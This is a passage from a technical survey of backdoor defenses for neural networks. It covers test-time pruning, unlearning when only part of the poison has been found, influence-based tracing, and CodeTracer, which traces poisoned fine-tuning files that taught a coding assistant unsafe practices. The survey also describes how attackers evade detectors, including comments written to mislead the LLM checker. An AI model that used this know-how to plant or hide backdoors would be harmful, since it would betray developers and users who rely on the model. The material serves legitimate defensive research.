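If $x$ contains the trigger, the neurons it activates should include backdoor neurons. Pruning them stops the backdoor, so other triggered images in the batch are no longer given the attacker's label either. If $x$ is clean, pruning affects only ordinary predictions. DDP stops pruning when the network's accuracy falls below a limit, because damaging the network badly would change many predictions whether or not $x$ contained the trigger.

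DDP therefore detects a triggered image partly through the other triggered images in the batch. Suppose pruning changes the predictions of five clean images whichever image guides it. In a batch of 100 with ten triggered images, a triggered image could score up to 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a clean one. With only one triggered image, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.05, and a small random difference could reverse their order.

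### From flagged images to pruned neurons

TTBD treats the ten images with the highest TeCo scores, or the six with the highest DDP scores, as triggered. It then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the backdoor, using the Shapley value as in Shapley pruning. To do this, it measures how many flagged images keep their original predictions as neurons are removed, instead of stamping a reconstructed trigger on clean images. TTBD doesn't need correct labels because the original prediction for a triggered image is normally the attacker's target class.

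Some of the flagged images may be clean, so deleting every neuron with a high score would damage the network. Like the version of Shapley pruning that uses no real images, TTBD therefore also ranks neurons by their contribution to accuracy, which it measures on the whole batch. It deletes only neurons that are in both the top $k$ for the flagged images and the bottom $m$ for accuracy on the batch.

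The second ranking averages the size of each neuron's effect and ignores its direction:

$$\hat{\phi}_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big|V\big(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}\big) - V\big(S_\pi^i\big)\Big|$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is a random order of deletion, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons that remain after neuron $i$ is deleted, and $V$ is the network's accuracy on the batch, with the original predictions as labels. If a neuron raises accuracy by four points in half the orders and lowers it by four points in the other half, its ordinary Shapley value is zero. The version with absolute values scores it four, so TTBD would be less likely to delete it. Both rankings use only about 40 sampled orders.

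#### Why a few wrong images do little harm

Suppose five of the six flagged images are triggered and one is a clean picture of a ship. Deleting a crucial backdoor neuron could change five of the six predictions, while deleting a neuron that matters only for ships could change one, so the backdoor neuron scores much higher. If the batch contains other ships, the second ranking also protects the ship neuron.

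Triggered images that TTBD fails to flag matter even less, provided it flags enough others. They would be a bigger problem if TTBD fine-tuned the network on the unflagged images, because they would act like poisoned samples in a clean set. TTBD avoids this by pruning without fine-tuning, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

### Results with 100 mixed images

Guan, Liang and He tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, the input-aware attack, a clean-label attack called SIG, and two attacks with hard-to-see triggers, LF and SSBA. They mostly poisoned 1% of the training data, but raised this to 10% when an attack did not work otherwise. On Tiny-ImageNet, they tested six of these attacks at the 10% rate.

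The table gives mean ASR, then mean clean accuracy, both in per cent. Fine-pruning and ANP used 5% of the clean training data (2,500 images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for Tiny-ImageNet). TTBD used 100 unlabelled images, ten of them triggered.

| Method | PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 88.18 / 92.31 | 85.40 / 89.88 | 99.01 / 54.31 |
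| Fine-pruning | 66.09 / 92.51 | 83.11 / 89.91 | 87.04 / 50.90 |
| ANP | 12.65 / 87.82 | – | 46.11 / 50.33 |
| TTBD with TeCo | 1.55 / 89.35 | 65.59 / 87.45 | 2.12 / 50.96 |
| TTBD with DDP | 2.32 / 89.67 | 2.64 / 87.57 | 2.11 / 50.12 |

On PreAct-ResNet18, both detectors led to a low ASR, and accuracy fell by less than three points on CIFAR-10. On VGG19, only DDP worked reliably. With TeCo, five of the seven backdoors kept an ASR above 80%, although the WaNet backdoor almost disappeared. The pruning step was the same for both detectors, so TeCo's failure comes from the images it selected.

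ANP did worse here than in Wu and Wang's tests, but the attacks, network and poisoning rate all differed, and Guan, Liang and He were testing ANP as a competitor to TTBD. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clean images one triggered image can replace. TTBD's results are still striking, because 100 images, ten of them triggered, would be very little data for most repair methods.

With DDP, accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell by about four points, and by as much as ten for the input-aware attack. Guan, Liang and He attribute this to the lack of fine-tuning and to a network with fewer spare neurons. The batch also has only ninety clean images, so the second ranking has no examples of more than half of the dataset's 200 classes.

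### Changing the batch size and the batch poison share

For the next experiments, Guan, Liang and He used VGG19 on CIFAR-10 with DDP. They first varied the share of triggered images in a batch of 100, then varied the batch size while keeping 10% of the images triggered. The table combines the results of both series, ordered by the number of triggered images.

| Images in the batch | Batch poison share | Triggered images | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
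|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 2.79 | 87.00 |
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 2.62 | 86.88 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 2.64 | 87.57 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 2.06 | 87.94 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.74 | 87.68 |

Five triggered images were enough to bring the mean ASR below 3%, whether the batch had 50 images or 100. With 20 triggered images, the mean ASR was about 2%. Accuracy changed by about one point across the table.

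Guan, Liang and He conclude that TTBD works better with a larger batch or a higher share of poisoned images. The averages support this more clearly than the results for individual attacks. When the batch grew from 50 to 200 images, the ASR rose slightly for four of the seven attacks. The average still fell, mostly because WaNet's ASR dropped from 5.44% to 2.53%. When the poisoned share rose from 5% to 20%, the ASR fell for five attacks and rose for two. Differences of a percentage point or two could easily be due to which images happened to be in the batch.

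These tests stop at 20% triggered images, and a much higher share might make removal harder. TTBD spares neurons that matter to the batch as a whole, and it counts the attacker's label as correct for triggered images. If 90 of 100 images were triggered, deleting a backdoor neuron could change most of the predictions in the batch. The second ranking would then rate that neuron as essential, and TTBD would spare it.

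### How many triggered images a batch contains

Researchers can put exactly five triggered images in a test batch, but the number varies in real traffic. If 1% of incoming images are triggered, a batch of 100 has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of containing none, which would leave TTBD with nothing to find. The next table shows how many images a defender would need to have a 95% chance of collecting at least one triggered image, and how many to have the same chance of collecting at least five, the smallest number in the VGG19 tests.

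| Share of triggered inputs | Chance of none in 100 images | Images for at least one | Images for at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 299 | 913 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 | 181 |
| 10% | below 0.01% | 29 | 89 |
| 20% | below 0.01% | 14 | 44 |

At a share of 5%, a batch of 100 contains five triggered images on average. If a batch contains five or fewer, the list of six flagged images must include at least one clean image, even if the detector ranks every triggered image first. This happens in about 62% of batches if the number of triggered images varies at random. The low ASR in the 5% test therefore shows that TTBD can tolerate at least one clean image on a list of six.

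For TeCo, Guan, Liang and He flagged ten images, the number of triggered images in the standard batch. A real defender doesn't know this number. If only two of 100 images were triggered, a list of ten would be at least 80% clean.

### Pooling batches when triggered images are rare

An attacker can avoid attention by using the trigger rarely. Guan, Liang and He simulated this with the trigger in 1% of the images, and some batches contained no triggered images. Their defender pooled 20 batches and combined TeCo with DDP to choose the suspect images.

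In the pooled test, the mean ASR over the seven attacks fell to 5.70%, but clean accuracy dropped from 92.31% to 84.50%. The largest drop in accuracy was almost 12 points, for SSBA. The paper does not name the architecture for this test, but the figures before repair are identical to those for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. With an ordinary batch of 100 images, ten of them triggered, TTBD with DDP left that network with an ASR of 2.32% and an accuracy of 89.67%.

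If the pooled batches also had 100 images each, the pool contained 2,000 images, about 20 of them triggered. On VGG19, 20 triggered images in a batch of 100 or 200 gave the best results. Pooling can supply as many triggered images, but it also adds many more clean ones that the detector might flag by mistake.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of triggered images and 1% of clean ones. In a batch with ten triggered images and 90 clean ones, it would flag about nine triggered images and one clean image. In a pool with 20 triggered images and 1,980 clean ones, it would flag about 18 triggered images and 20 clean ones, so more than half of the flagged images would be clean even though the detector's error rates are the same. This could explain why accuracy fell so much more in the pooled test.

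### Replacing the detected images with random ones

To check whether detection matters, Guan, Liang and He guided the pruning with images chosen at random from the batch. They also tried a simpler way of ranking neurons, using the images that DDP detected. Both tests used PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Images that guide the pruning | Ranking of neurons | Mean ASR (%) | Mean clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
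| Before repair | – | 88.18 | 92.31 |
| Random | Shapley values | 65.23 | 83.73 |
| Detected by DDP | Activation | 16.37 | 88.17 |
| Detected by DDP | Shapley values | 2.32 | 89.67 |

With random images, the network lost more than eight points of accuracy and the backdoor usually survived. The ASR stayed above 78% for five of the seven attacks but fell to 10.90% for BadNets and 8.42% for SSBA. Chance may have contributed to this variation, because six images drawn at random from a batch of 100 with ten triggered ones include at least one triggered image about 48% of the time.

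Ranking neurons by activation left a mean attack success rate of 16.37%, and the BadNets backdoor still worked on half of the triggered images. Guan, Liang and He explain that activation does not directly measure how much a neuron matters to the backdoor, and that clean images among the flagged ones make the ranking worse.

TTBD flags a fixed number of images whatever their scores, so it would prune neurons based on clean images alone if the model had no backdoor, or if a backdoored model's batch happened to be clean. The random test also suggests what this could do to the model. A defender could avoid such pruning by requiring a minimum TeCo or DDP score first, but would then have to choose the minimum.

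### Checking the repair, and attacks during collection

After the repair, the defender can check whether the images TTBD flagged still receive the suspected target class, which clean images cannot show. But six failed attacks are compatible with a true ASR of up to 39%, even if all six images are triggered and the method had not used them before. The test is weaker here because the method used the same images to choose the neurons. A defender with 20 triggered images could keep some back for checking, if the detector is accurate enough to identify them.

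By the time a defender has collected ten triggered images, the attacker has used the trigger ten times. At the ASR of about 88% that Guan, Liang and He measured before repair, about nine of those attempts would have succeeded. TTBD can prevent later attacks, but it needs triggered inputs from earlier ones. In the pooled test, the defender also has to wait for 20 batches.

An attacker who knows about TeCo and controls training can sometimes evade it with little loss of attack success or clean accuracy, but not on every dataset or with every trigger. Liu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that makes the model respond similarly to corruption of triggered and clean images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered TeCo's AUC for SSBA from 0.87 to 0.59, while the ASR stayed at 92% and clean accuracy fell by three points. The change worked much less well for BadNets, whose ASR fell from 95% to 30%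 at the same setting. On GTSRB and CIFAR-100, TeCo still had an AUC of about 0.91 against the modified SSBA attack.

Such an attacker might also manipulate the batch. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes that methods which update a model on unlabelled incoming data rely on that data being trustworthy. Its attack uses the updates to give a clean model backdoor-like behaviour, without access to training. The attack does not apply directly to TTBD, because TTBD deletes neurons and does no training. But an attacker could presumably send images designed to get high detection scores, so that TTBD prunes useful neurons or fills its short list with the wrong images.

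### Later methods and more hostile input streams

Some later methods also learn from triggered inputs as they arrive. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) filters triggered images while the model is in use, extracts the trigger from them and uses it to unlearn the backdoor. Like TTBD, it repairs the model. Many other methods only detect triggered inputs or correct their predictions, so the backdoor remains and the defender has to keep checking inputs.

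#### Correcting predictions after one and ten triggered images

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, measure how much each additional triggered image helps. Their method, FIRE, uses 100 clean images and a stream of inputs that another detector has flagged. It assumes that the trigger shifts the network's activations in roughly the same direction for every image. FIRE estimates this direction in a given layer as

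$$\hat{b} = \lambda\big(\hat{\mu}_{\text{trig}} - \hat{\mu}_{\text{clean}}\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{\mu}_{\text{trig}} - \hat{\mu}_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

where $\hat{\mu}_{\text{trig}}$ and $\hat{\mu}_{\text{clean}}$ are the average activations for the triggered images so far and for the clean images. The third average, $\hat{\mu}_{\text{dist}}$, comes from blurred and recoloured copies of the triggered images, in which the trigger should be weaker. FIRE gives both differences equal weight. It subtracts $\hat{b}$ from an image's activations and passes the result through the rest of the network. It tries several layers, starting near the input, and returns the first prediction that differs from the original.

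The main tests used streams in which every input was triggered. Across seven backdoor attacks on a PreAct-ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, FIRE correctly labelled an average of 22% of the images that came first in a stream and 73% of those that came tenth. The networks' average accuracy on clean images was about 90%. In a separate experiment, Ahlers and colleagues used the real trigger to make 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. With these pairs and the best layer for each attack, their accuracy on triggered images averaged two percentage points below the networks' accuracy on clean images.

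More triggered images did not always help. On GTSRB, performance fell between the first and tenth positions for three of the seven backdoors, including a nine-point drop for the input-aware one. Correcting a prediction is also a stricter test than removing a backdoor, because if a triggered image gets a wrong label other than the attacker's, it counts as a failure for FIRE but still lowers the ASR.

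#### Streams with mostly triggered images

The published TTBD tests use shares from 1% to 20%, and none of them lets the attacker change the share over time. Xu and colleagues tested such changes with their method, PRISM, which checks the suspect model's prediction against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If CLIP scores the predicted class too low relative to the other classes, PRISM replaces the prediction with CLIP's.

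PRISM sets the limit for "too little" support from CLIP separately for each class. It calculates each limit from a running average and spread of that support, and updates both only with images whose predictions it accepts. It needs no clean set and uses a single batch of unlabelled images for its starting period.

Against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average ASR from 96.4% to 0.8%, and accuracy rose slightly. Xu and colleagues also tested it on three harder streams: one in which over 90% of the images were triggered, one that alternated between waves of clean and triggered images, and one that contained triggered images from the start, while PRISM was still estimating its limits. In all three, the ASR stayed below 20% and accuracy fell by less than five points. In a separate test with 50 times as many triggered images as clean ones, the ASR was about 12%.

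PRISM can handle such streams because it does not rely on triggered images to locate the backdoor. A high share of triggered images can distort its estimates of normal behaviour, but PRISM rejects most of them before they affect the averages. TTBD has no comparable independent check, so these results do not show that it would work on the same streams.

PRISM's protection depends on CLIP. When Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor in CLIP with the same trigger and target class as the suspect model's, the attack success rate was 100%. It fell to 0% when CLIP's backdoor had the same trigger but a different target class, because the two models then predicted different classes for triggered images.

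## Removal when only part of the poisoned training data has been found

If a defender deletes only the poisoned samples they have found and retrains the network, the ones they missed can implant the same backdoor again.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the effect of bad training data from a model when the developer has identified only part of that data. Earlier work on machine unlearning mostly dealt with privacy, where people ask a company to delete their records and the company knows exactly which ones to remove. Retraining without those records is then the ideal result, and other methods try to approximate it with less computation. With backdoors, retraining without the identified data is ideal only if the developer has found all the poisoned samples.

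### How much poison is left after deletion

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and the defender finds and removes 250 of them. The poisoning rate falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| Discovery share | Poisoned images deleted | Poisoned images left | New training poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 450 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 400 | 100 | 0.2% |
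| 90% | 450 | 50 | 0.1% |

Goel and colleagues also planted backdoors with 100 poisoned images, the number left here after the defender finds 80% of the 500. If 100 images are enough to plant a backdoor, deleting the other 400 does not prevent one.

Finding even a small share of the poison can take a lot of work. Goel and colleagues assume that the known poison is a random sample of all the poison, as it would be if a developer carefully inspected a random part of the training set. On average, inspecting 10% of the data this way finds 10% of the poison. A defender would therefore have to check about 5,000 images to find 50 of the 500 poisoned ones, and about 40,000 to find 400, even if they never overlooked one. Finding a single poisoned image takes much less work. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.2% are poisoned,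 the sample must contain about 1,500 images for the same chance.

### Five methods at discovery shares from 10% to 100%

Goel and colleagues used a BadNets trigger that turns about three pixels in the bottom right corner white, and relabelled the poisoned images as class zero. They poisoned 0.2%, 1% or 2% of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then gave each method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

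The table shows how each method uses the data and how it changed accuracy on images without the trigger. The accuracy changes are averages over the different shares of poisoned data found, with 1% of the training data poisoned.

| Method | Use of the known poison | Use of the remaining data | Accuracy change, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None | Trains a new network | +0.8 / +0.2 |
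| Fine-tuning | None | Continues training | +1.0 / +0.4 |
| Scrub | Raises the loss | Continues training and imitates the original network | +0.7 / +0.1 |
| Bad Teacher | Imitates a random network | Imitates the original network | +0.3 / 0.0 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Finds weights that matter to it | Checks whether those weights also matter here | −8.9 / −3.3 |

Goel and colleagues measured removal by counting how many triggered test images the network classified correctly, which is a stricter test than requiring a low attack success rate (ASR).

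At a 1% poisoning rate, retraining did not help when the defender had found less than 80% of the poison. Fine-tuning and Scrub also did badly, since they keep training on the poison that the defender missed. Bad Teacher failed because it trains the model to make random predictions on the known poison, and these are no closer to the correct labels. When the defender had found only 10% of the poison, or 50 images, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) was the only method that restored most of the accuracy on triggered images. Goel and colleagues report similar trends at poisoning rates of 0.2% and 2%, although they state the 80% limit only for 1% and 2%.

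Scrub did much better on PCam, a set of medical images with two classes. With only two classes, raising the loss for a wrong label leaves only the correct one.

A defender could also use the poisoned samples already found to search for the rest. Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible with few examples of a well-hidden trigger, since even a small CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers. But the trigger in their tests isn't well hidden, and anyone who noticed the same white pixels in 50 images could search the whole training set for them. The tests are therefore most relevant to triggers that a defender cannot recognise.

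### Selective Synaptic Dampening

SSD changes weights directly, without training, so the network cannot relearn the backdoor from the remaining poison. It calculates how important each weight is to the known poison and to the training set as a whole. A weight's importance is roughly the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, so it is high if a small change in the weight would strongly affect the loss.

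If $I_i^f$ is the importance of weight $\theta_i$ to the known poison and $I_i$ is its importance to the training set, the dampening rule is

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases}\min\!\left(\dfrac{\lambda\, I_i}{I_i^f},\,1\right)\theta_i & \text{if } I_i^f > \alpha\, I_i\\[2ex] \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the threshold for changing a weight and $\lambda$ controls how much the weight shrinks. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is 50 times as important to the known poison as to the training set shrinks to a fiftieth of its value, while a weight that is five times as important stays the same.

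The poisoned images that the defender missed also count towards $I_i$, but they have little effect on the average. Suppose a weight has an importance of 1 for every poisoned image and 0 for every clean one. At a 1% poisoning rate, its average importance over the training set is 0.01, so the ratio is 100. The ratio is the same whether the defender has found 50 poisoned images or all 500, which helps explain why SSD works when only a small share of the poison has been found. At a 10% poisoning rate, the ratio would be only 10, and the weight would be harder to tell from ordinary ones.

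SSD also depends on the backdoor being concentrated in a few weights. Goel and colleagues tested this by comparing the backdoor with an attack that swapped the labels of half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs. A few weights had importance ratios as high as about 800 with the backdoor, but no ratio reached 200 with the swapped labels, and SSD did not repair that network at all.

The main drawback of SSD is that it reduces accuracy, by an average of almost nine points on CIFAR-10. Goel and colleagues chose the settings from 50 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, giving equal weight to validation accuracy and the share of known poisoned images whose predicted class changed. Some repaired networks still lost up to 20 points.

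### Potion

*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) revised SSD, which the same three researchers had developed for privacy requests. It changed how SSD measures importance and chooses the threshold.

#### More stable importance scores

If SSD underestimates a weight's importance to the training set, it may shrink a weight that the network needs. For example, a weight with an importance of 0.02 to the known poison and 0.01 to the training set has a ratio of 2. If SSD estimates the second number as 0.0005, the ratio becomes 40, which may be high enough for SSD to shrink the weight.

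Potion uses a score that requires no labels:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k)\rVert_2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

In this formula, $f(x_k)$ is the list of the network's outputs for image $x_k$, and $\lVert f(x_k)\rVert_2$ is its Euclidean length. An earlier version of the score, loss-free SSD, used the squared length. The derivative of the square is $2\lVert f(x_k)\rVert_2$ times the derivative of the length, so an image whose outputs had five times the length counted five times as much. Schoepf and colleagues found that squaring produced more extreme scores, including more that were close to zero.

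#### Searching for the threshold

Potion keeps $\lambda$ at 1 and searches only for $\alpha$. It starts with a high threshold, which changes few weights, and lowers it in steps. After each step, it checks how many of the known poisoned images still receive the attacker's label. It looks for the threshold that solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\;\big|\,\rho\,A_f(\infty) - A_f(\alpha)\,\big|$$

where $A_f(\alpha)$ is the share of known poisoned images that still get the attacker's label at threshold $\alpha$. An infinite threshold leaves the network unchanged, so $A_f(\infty)$ is the share before repair. Schoepf and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.2, which means that the search stops when the share has fallen to about a fifth of its original value.

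The target $\rho$ is above zero because about one in ten poisoned CIFAR-10 images already belonged to class zero. The attacker's label is correct for these images, so a repaired network should still give it. In the tests, setting $\rho$ below about 0.1 damaged the network, and setting it above about 0.5 left part of the backdoor in place.

Accuracy on the remaining training data would be a misleading measure of whether a repair worked. If 450 poisoned images remain and the repair works perfectly, the network's predictions for about 405 of them change from the attacker's label to the correct one. The data still has the attacker's label for those images, so measured accuracy falls by 0.8 points even though the network has improved.

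#### Results from one poisoned image to all of them

Schoepf and colleagues repeated Goel and colleagues' backdoor tests and added one in which the defender has found a single poisoned image. At poisoning rates of 0.2%, 1% and 2%, the attacker has poisoned 100, 500 and 1,000 images, so a defender who has found 10% of them has found 10, 50 and 100.

The next table gives averages over both datasets and all three poisoning rates. The removal score is the network's accuracy on triggered images as a percentage of the accuracy it would have after retraining without any poison. The number after the slash is the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

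| Method | 10% to 100% of the poison found | One poisoned image found |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2 / 0.0 | 18.2 / 0.0 |
| Retraining | 40.7 / 0.0 | 19.5 / +0.1 |
| SSD, Goel and colleagues' settings | 83.4 / −5.7 | 18.2 / 0.0 |
| SSD, Potion's search | 87.5 / −3.8 | 18.2 / 0.0 |
| Loss-free SSD, Potion's search | 92.5 / −2.6 | 60.6 / −5.9 |
| Potion | 93.7 / −1.4 | 68.0 / −1.3 |

The results for each poisoning rate are plotted as curves, without exact figures. But when between 10% and 100% of the poisoned data had been found, Potion's removal scores had a standard deviation of two points, compared with 32 for retraining. Neither the poisoning rate nor the share of poisoned data found can therefore have affected Potion's scores much within this range.

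If the defender has found all the poison, retraining is still better than Potion, scoring almost 100% compared with 94.5%. Potion is faster, taking about 11 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. But finding all the poison improves Potion's results only a little, and the network still misclassifies some triggered images.

With one known image, the result depends heavily on the size of the search steps. Potion normally increases its search parameter by 10% at a time. When Schoepf and colleagues increased it by 1% at a time, the average removal score fell from 68% to 50%. When they doubled it at each step, the score rose to 81%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. A likely reason is that the search stops as soon as the one known image changes class, even if the trigger still works on other images. Larger steps go past that point and remove more of the backdoor.

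A single image also has about a 10% chance on CIFAR-10 of already belonging to class zero. The attacker's label would then be correct, and the search could change it only by damaging the network.

#### Other triggers and larger images

Schoepf and colleagues also tested Potion on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, without changing the settings. They used Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The triggers were the BadNets patch, faint sine waves over the whole image, and a patch in a randomly chosen corner. In each test, the attacker poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images.

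| Trigger and dataset | No repair | Retraining, 10–100% found | Potion, 10–100% found | Potion, one image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Imagenette | 12.6 | 25.8 | 97.3 | 72.2 |
| Sine waves, Imagenette | 14.3 | 26.2 | 80.8 | 23.6 |
| Random corner, Imagenette | 56.3 | 65.4 | 97.7 | No removal |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 11.0 | 39.8 | 70.8 | 38.3 |
| Sine waves, ImageNet | 43.9 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 55.9 |
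| Random corner, ImageNet | 53.8 | 70.6 | 96.9 | No removal |

When the defender had found at least 10% of the poison, Potion reduced clean accuracy by an average of 0.4 to 2.1 points. Sine waves were harder to remove than patches, possibly because they are mixed into the entire image. The random-corner attack had only partly worked, so the unrepaired networks already scored over 50%, which makes the high scores after repair less impressive.

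### Resetting weights and training on the remaining data

Potion avoids training because the remaining data still contain poison. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, take a different approach with RELOAD, which resets some of the weights and then fine-tunes the network on those data. They designed it for privacy requests in which the company has already deleted the records and can no longer use them for unlearning. RELOAD instead uses the gradient of the loss over the full training set, $\nabla L(D)$, saved at the end of the original training. Subtracting the gradient for the remaining data gives the missing part:

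$$\nabla L(D_{\text{deleted}}) = \nabla L(D) - \nabla L(D_{\text{remaining}})$$

RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step in this direction, which raises the loss on the deleted data. It then finds weights where the deleted data's gradient is small compared with the full gradient, on the reasoning that they already fit the deleted data well. It gives these weights new random values and fine-tunes the network.

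In backdoor removal, the deleted data are the known poisoned samples. A defender who still has them can calculate their gradient directly and does not need the saved one.

Newatia and colleagues report that RELOAD achieved high accuracy on triggered images even when the defender had found only ten of the 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. This is surprising because RELOAD fine-tunes on data that still contain the other 90. Resetting the weights may damage the backdoor so much that fine-tuning on 90 poisoned images doesn't restore it, but the test doesn't show whether 450 or 900 would. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD, although it had performed poorly in Goel and colleagues' tests. The rankings of these methods evidently depend on details of the setup.

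### From one failure to the poison behind it

A defender may have no known poison at all, only an image that the deployed model got badly wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, use such an image to find the training samples responsible. They build on influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a prediction:

$$\mathrm{Infl}(z_i, z) = \nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

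Here $z$ is the misclassified image with the label the network gave it, $z_i$ is a training sample with its label, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. With this sign convention, a positive value means that training on $z_i$ made the wrong prediction more likely.

High influence alone is a poor sign of poison, because many clean images also have high influence scores. On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets backdoor, a method based on the raw scores found 67% of the poisoned images, but fewer than 3% of the images it flagged were poisoned.

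Δ-Influence blurs, rotates or recolours the misclassified image, gives it a random label, and measures how much each training sample's influence changes. Influence drops sharply for poisoned samples, because the altered image no longer combines the trigger with the attacker's label. For clean samples, it usually changes little or without a clear pattern. Δ-Influence repeats this with several alterations and flags a training sample if its influence drops by more than a set amount for nearly all of them.

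Li and colleagues tested three attacks on a ResNet-18, each time starting from one misclassified image. One attack uses a frequency trigger, which is a faint pattern across the whole image. Another, Witches' Brew, alters training images without changing their labels so that the network misclassifies one particular image. It is not a backdoor in the strict sense because it has no trigger that works on other images.

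| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Share of the poison found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 100% | 13.3% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 100% | 2.9% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% |

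When Li and colleagues retrained the network without the flagged images, attack success fell below 5% in all six cases, compared with three for the best competing methods. Deleting clean images along with the poison reduced accuracy only slightly. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, roughly 2,300 of the about 2,800 images flagged by Δ-Influence were clean, but they made up less than 5% of the training set.

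#### False alarms and the choice of repair

Retraining and fine-tuning worked best in these tests, while SSD and Scrub removed the poison but lowered accuracy considerably. Goel and colleagues had found that SSD was the only method that worked when only a small share of the poison had been found. The two results are compatible because the lists of suspects had different errors. Goel and colleagues' lists missed most of the poison but contained no clean images, whereas Δ-Influence's lists for the two backdoors contained nearly all the poison but consisted mostly of clean images.

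Retraining can still work when the detector flags some clean images, because this only removes some ordinary data, but it fails if too much poison remains. SSD can work when the detector misses some of the poison, but clean images among those flagged make ordinary weights look important to the backdoor. A defender would therefore need some idea of whether their detector tends to flag clean images or miss poisoned ones before choosing a repair.

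#### More than one failure

On Imagenette, with 10% of the training images poisoned, Li and colleagues compared using one, five and ten misclassified images to flag the poisoned training images. For BadNets, the share of flagged images that were actually poisoned rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and stayed there with ten. For the frequency trigger, it rose only from 26% to 29%. Accuracy after retraining hardly changed, and attack success was below 1% throughout, so one misclassified image was enough to remove the backdoor.

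Starting from a known poisoned training image is less reliable than starting from an observed failure. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of the poison found from 19.4% to 8.4%, and the attack still succeeded after retraining, although the same defense worked on CIFAR-100.

The defender also needs to know that the failure came from poison, because Δ-Influence might also flag the training samples that influenced an ordinary mistake. Setting the detection thresholds seems to require some samples already known to be poisoned, since Li and colleagues tuned the detectors on a small validation set to balance detection against false alarms.

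### Tracing a harmful code completion

Gradients are harder to use with a large language model, and the defender may not have saved any from training. CodeTracer, a 2026 system, compares the content of the training files instead. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, it starts from one harmful completion by a coding assistant, the prompt that led to it, and the fine-tuning data.

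CodeTracer first uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to summarise the unsafe behaviour without incidental details such as variable names. A second model, UniXcoder, then searches the training files for code with similar logic and keeps the 500 closest matches. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each match against the summary for the same unsafe pattern.

The researchers hid a small number of poisoned files among more than a million Python files from GitHub. These taught the model one of three unsafe practices, such as turning off certificate checks for web requests. CodeTracer missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned files, and removing the files it identified brought the ASR close to zero. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost about 33 cents. The miss rate stayed at a few per cent when the researchers padded the malicious code with filler or added comments meant to mislead GPT-4.1.

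Help Net Security notes that all three unsafe practices are common in ordinary code, so a low false-alarm rate is convincing only if the clean files in the test included enough code that uses them. CodeTracer is also limited to 500 candidates, so if an attacker had planted 1,000 files, it could find at most half of them from one completion. Retraining without the files it found might leave the backdoor in place.

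CodeTracer can search by content because a poisoned file normally contains the unsafe code that the attacker wants the model to write. An image classifier's poisoned training data has no equivalent content to search for. For example, a picture of a dog with a faint pattern and the label "cat" may not obviously resemble the image that the model misclassifies.

### Suspects from clustering

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) use suspected poisoned texts to work out the trigger, then train a text classifier to ignore it. Their method, TICU, finds these texts with CUBE, which groups texts by the model's internal representations of them. Poisoned texts tend to form small, dense clusters because they share a trigger.

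TICU looks for words or phrases that are unusually frequent among the suspects, or for a shared sentence structure. It adds this estimated trigger to clean texts and minimises

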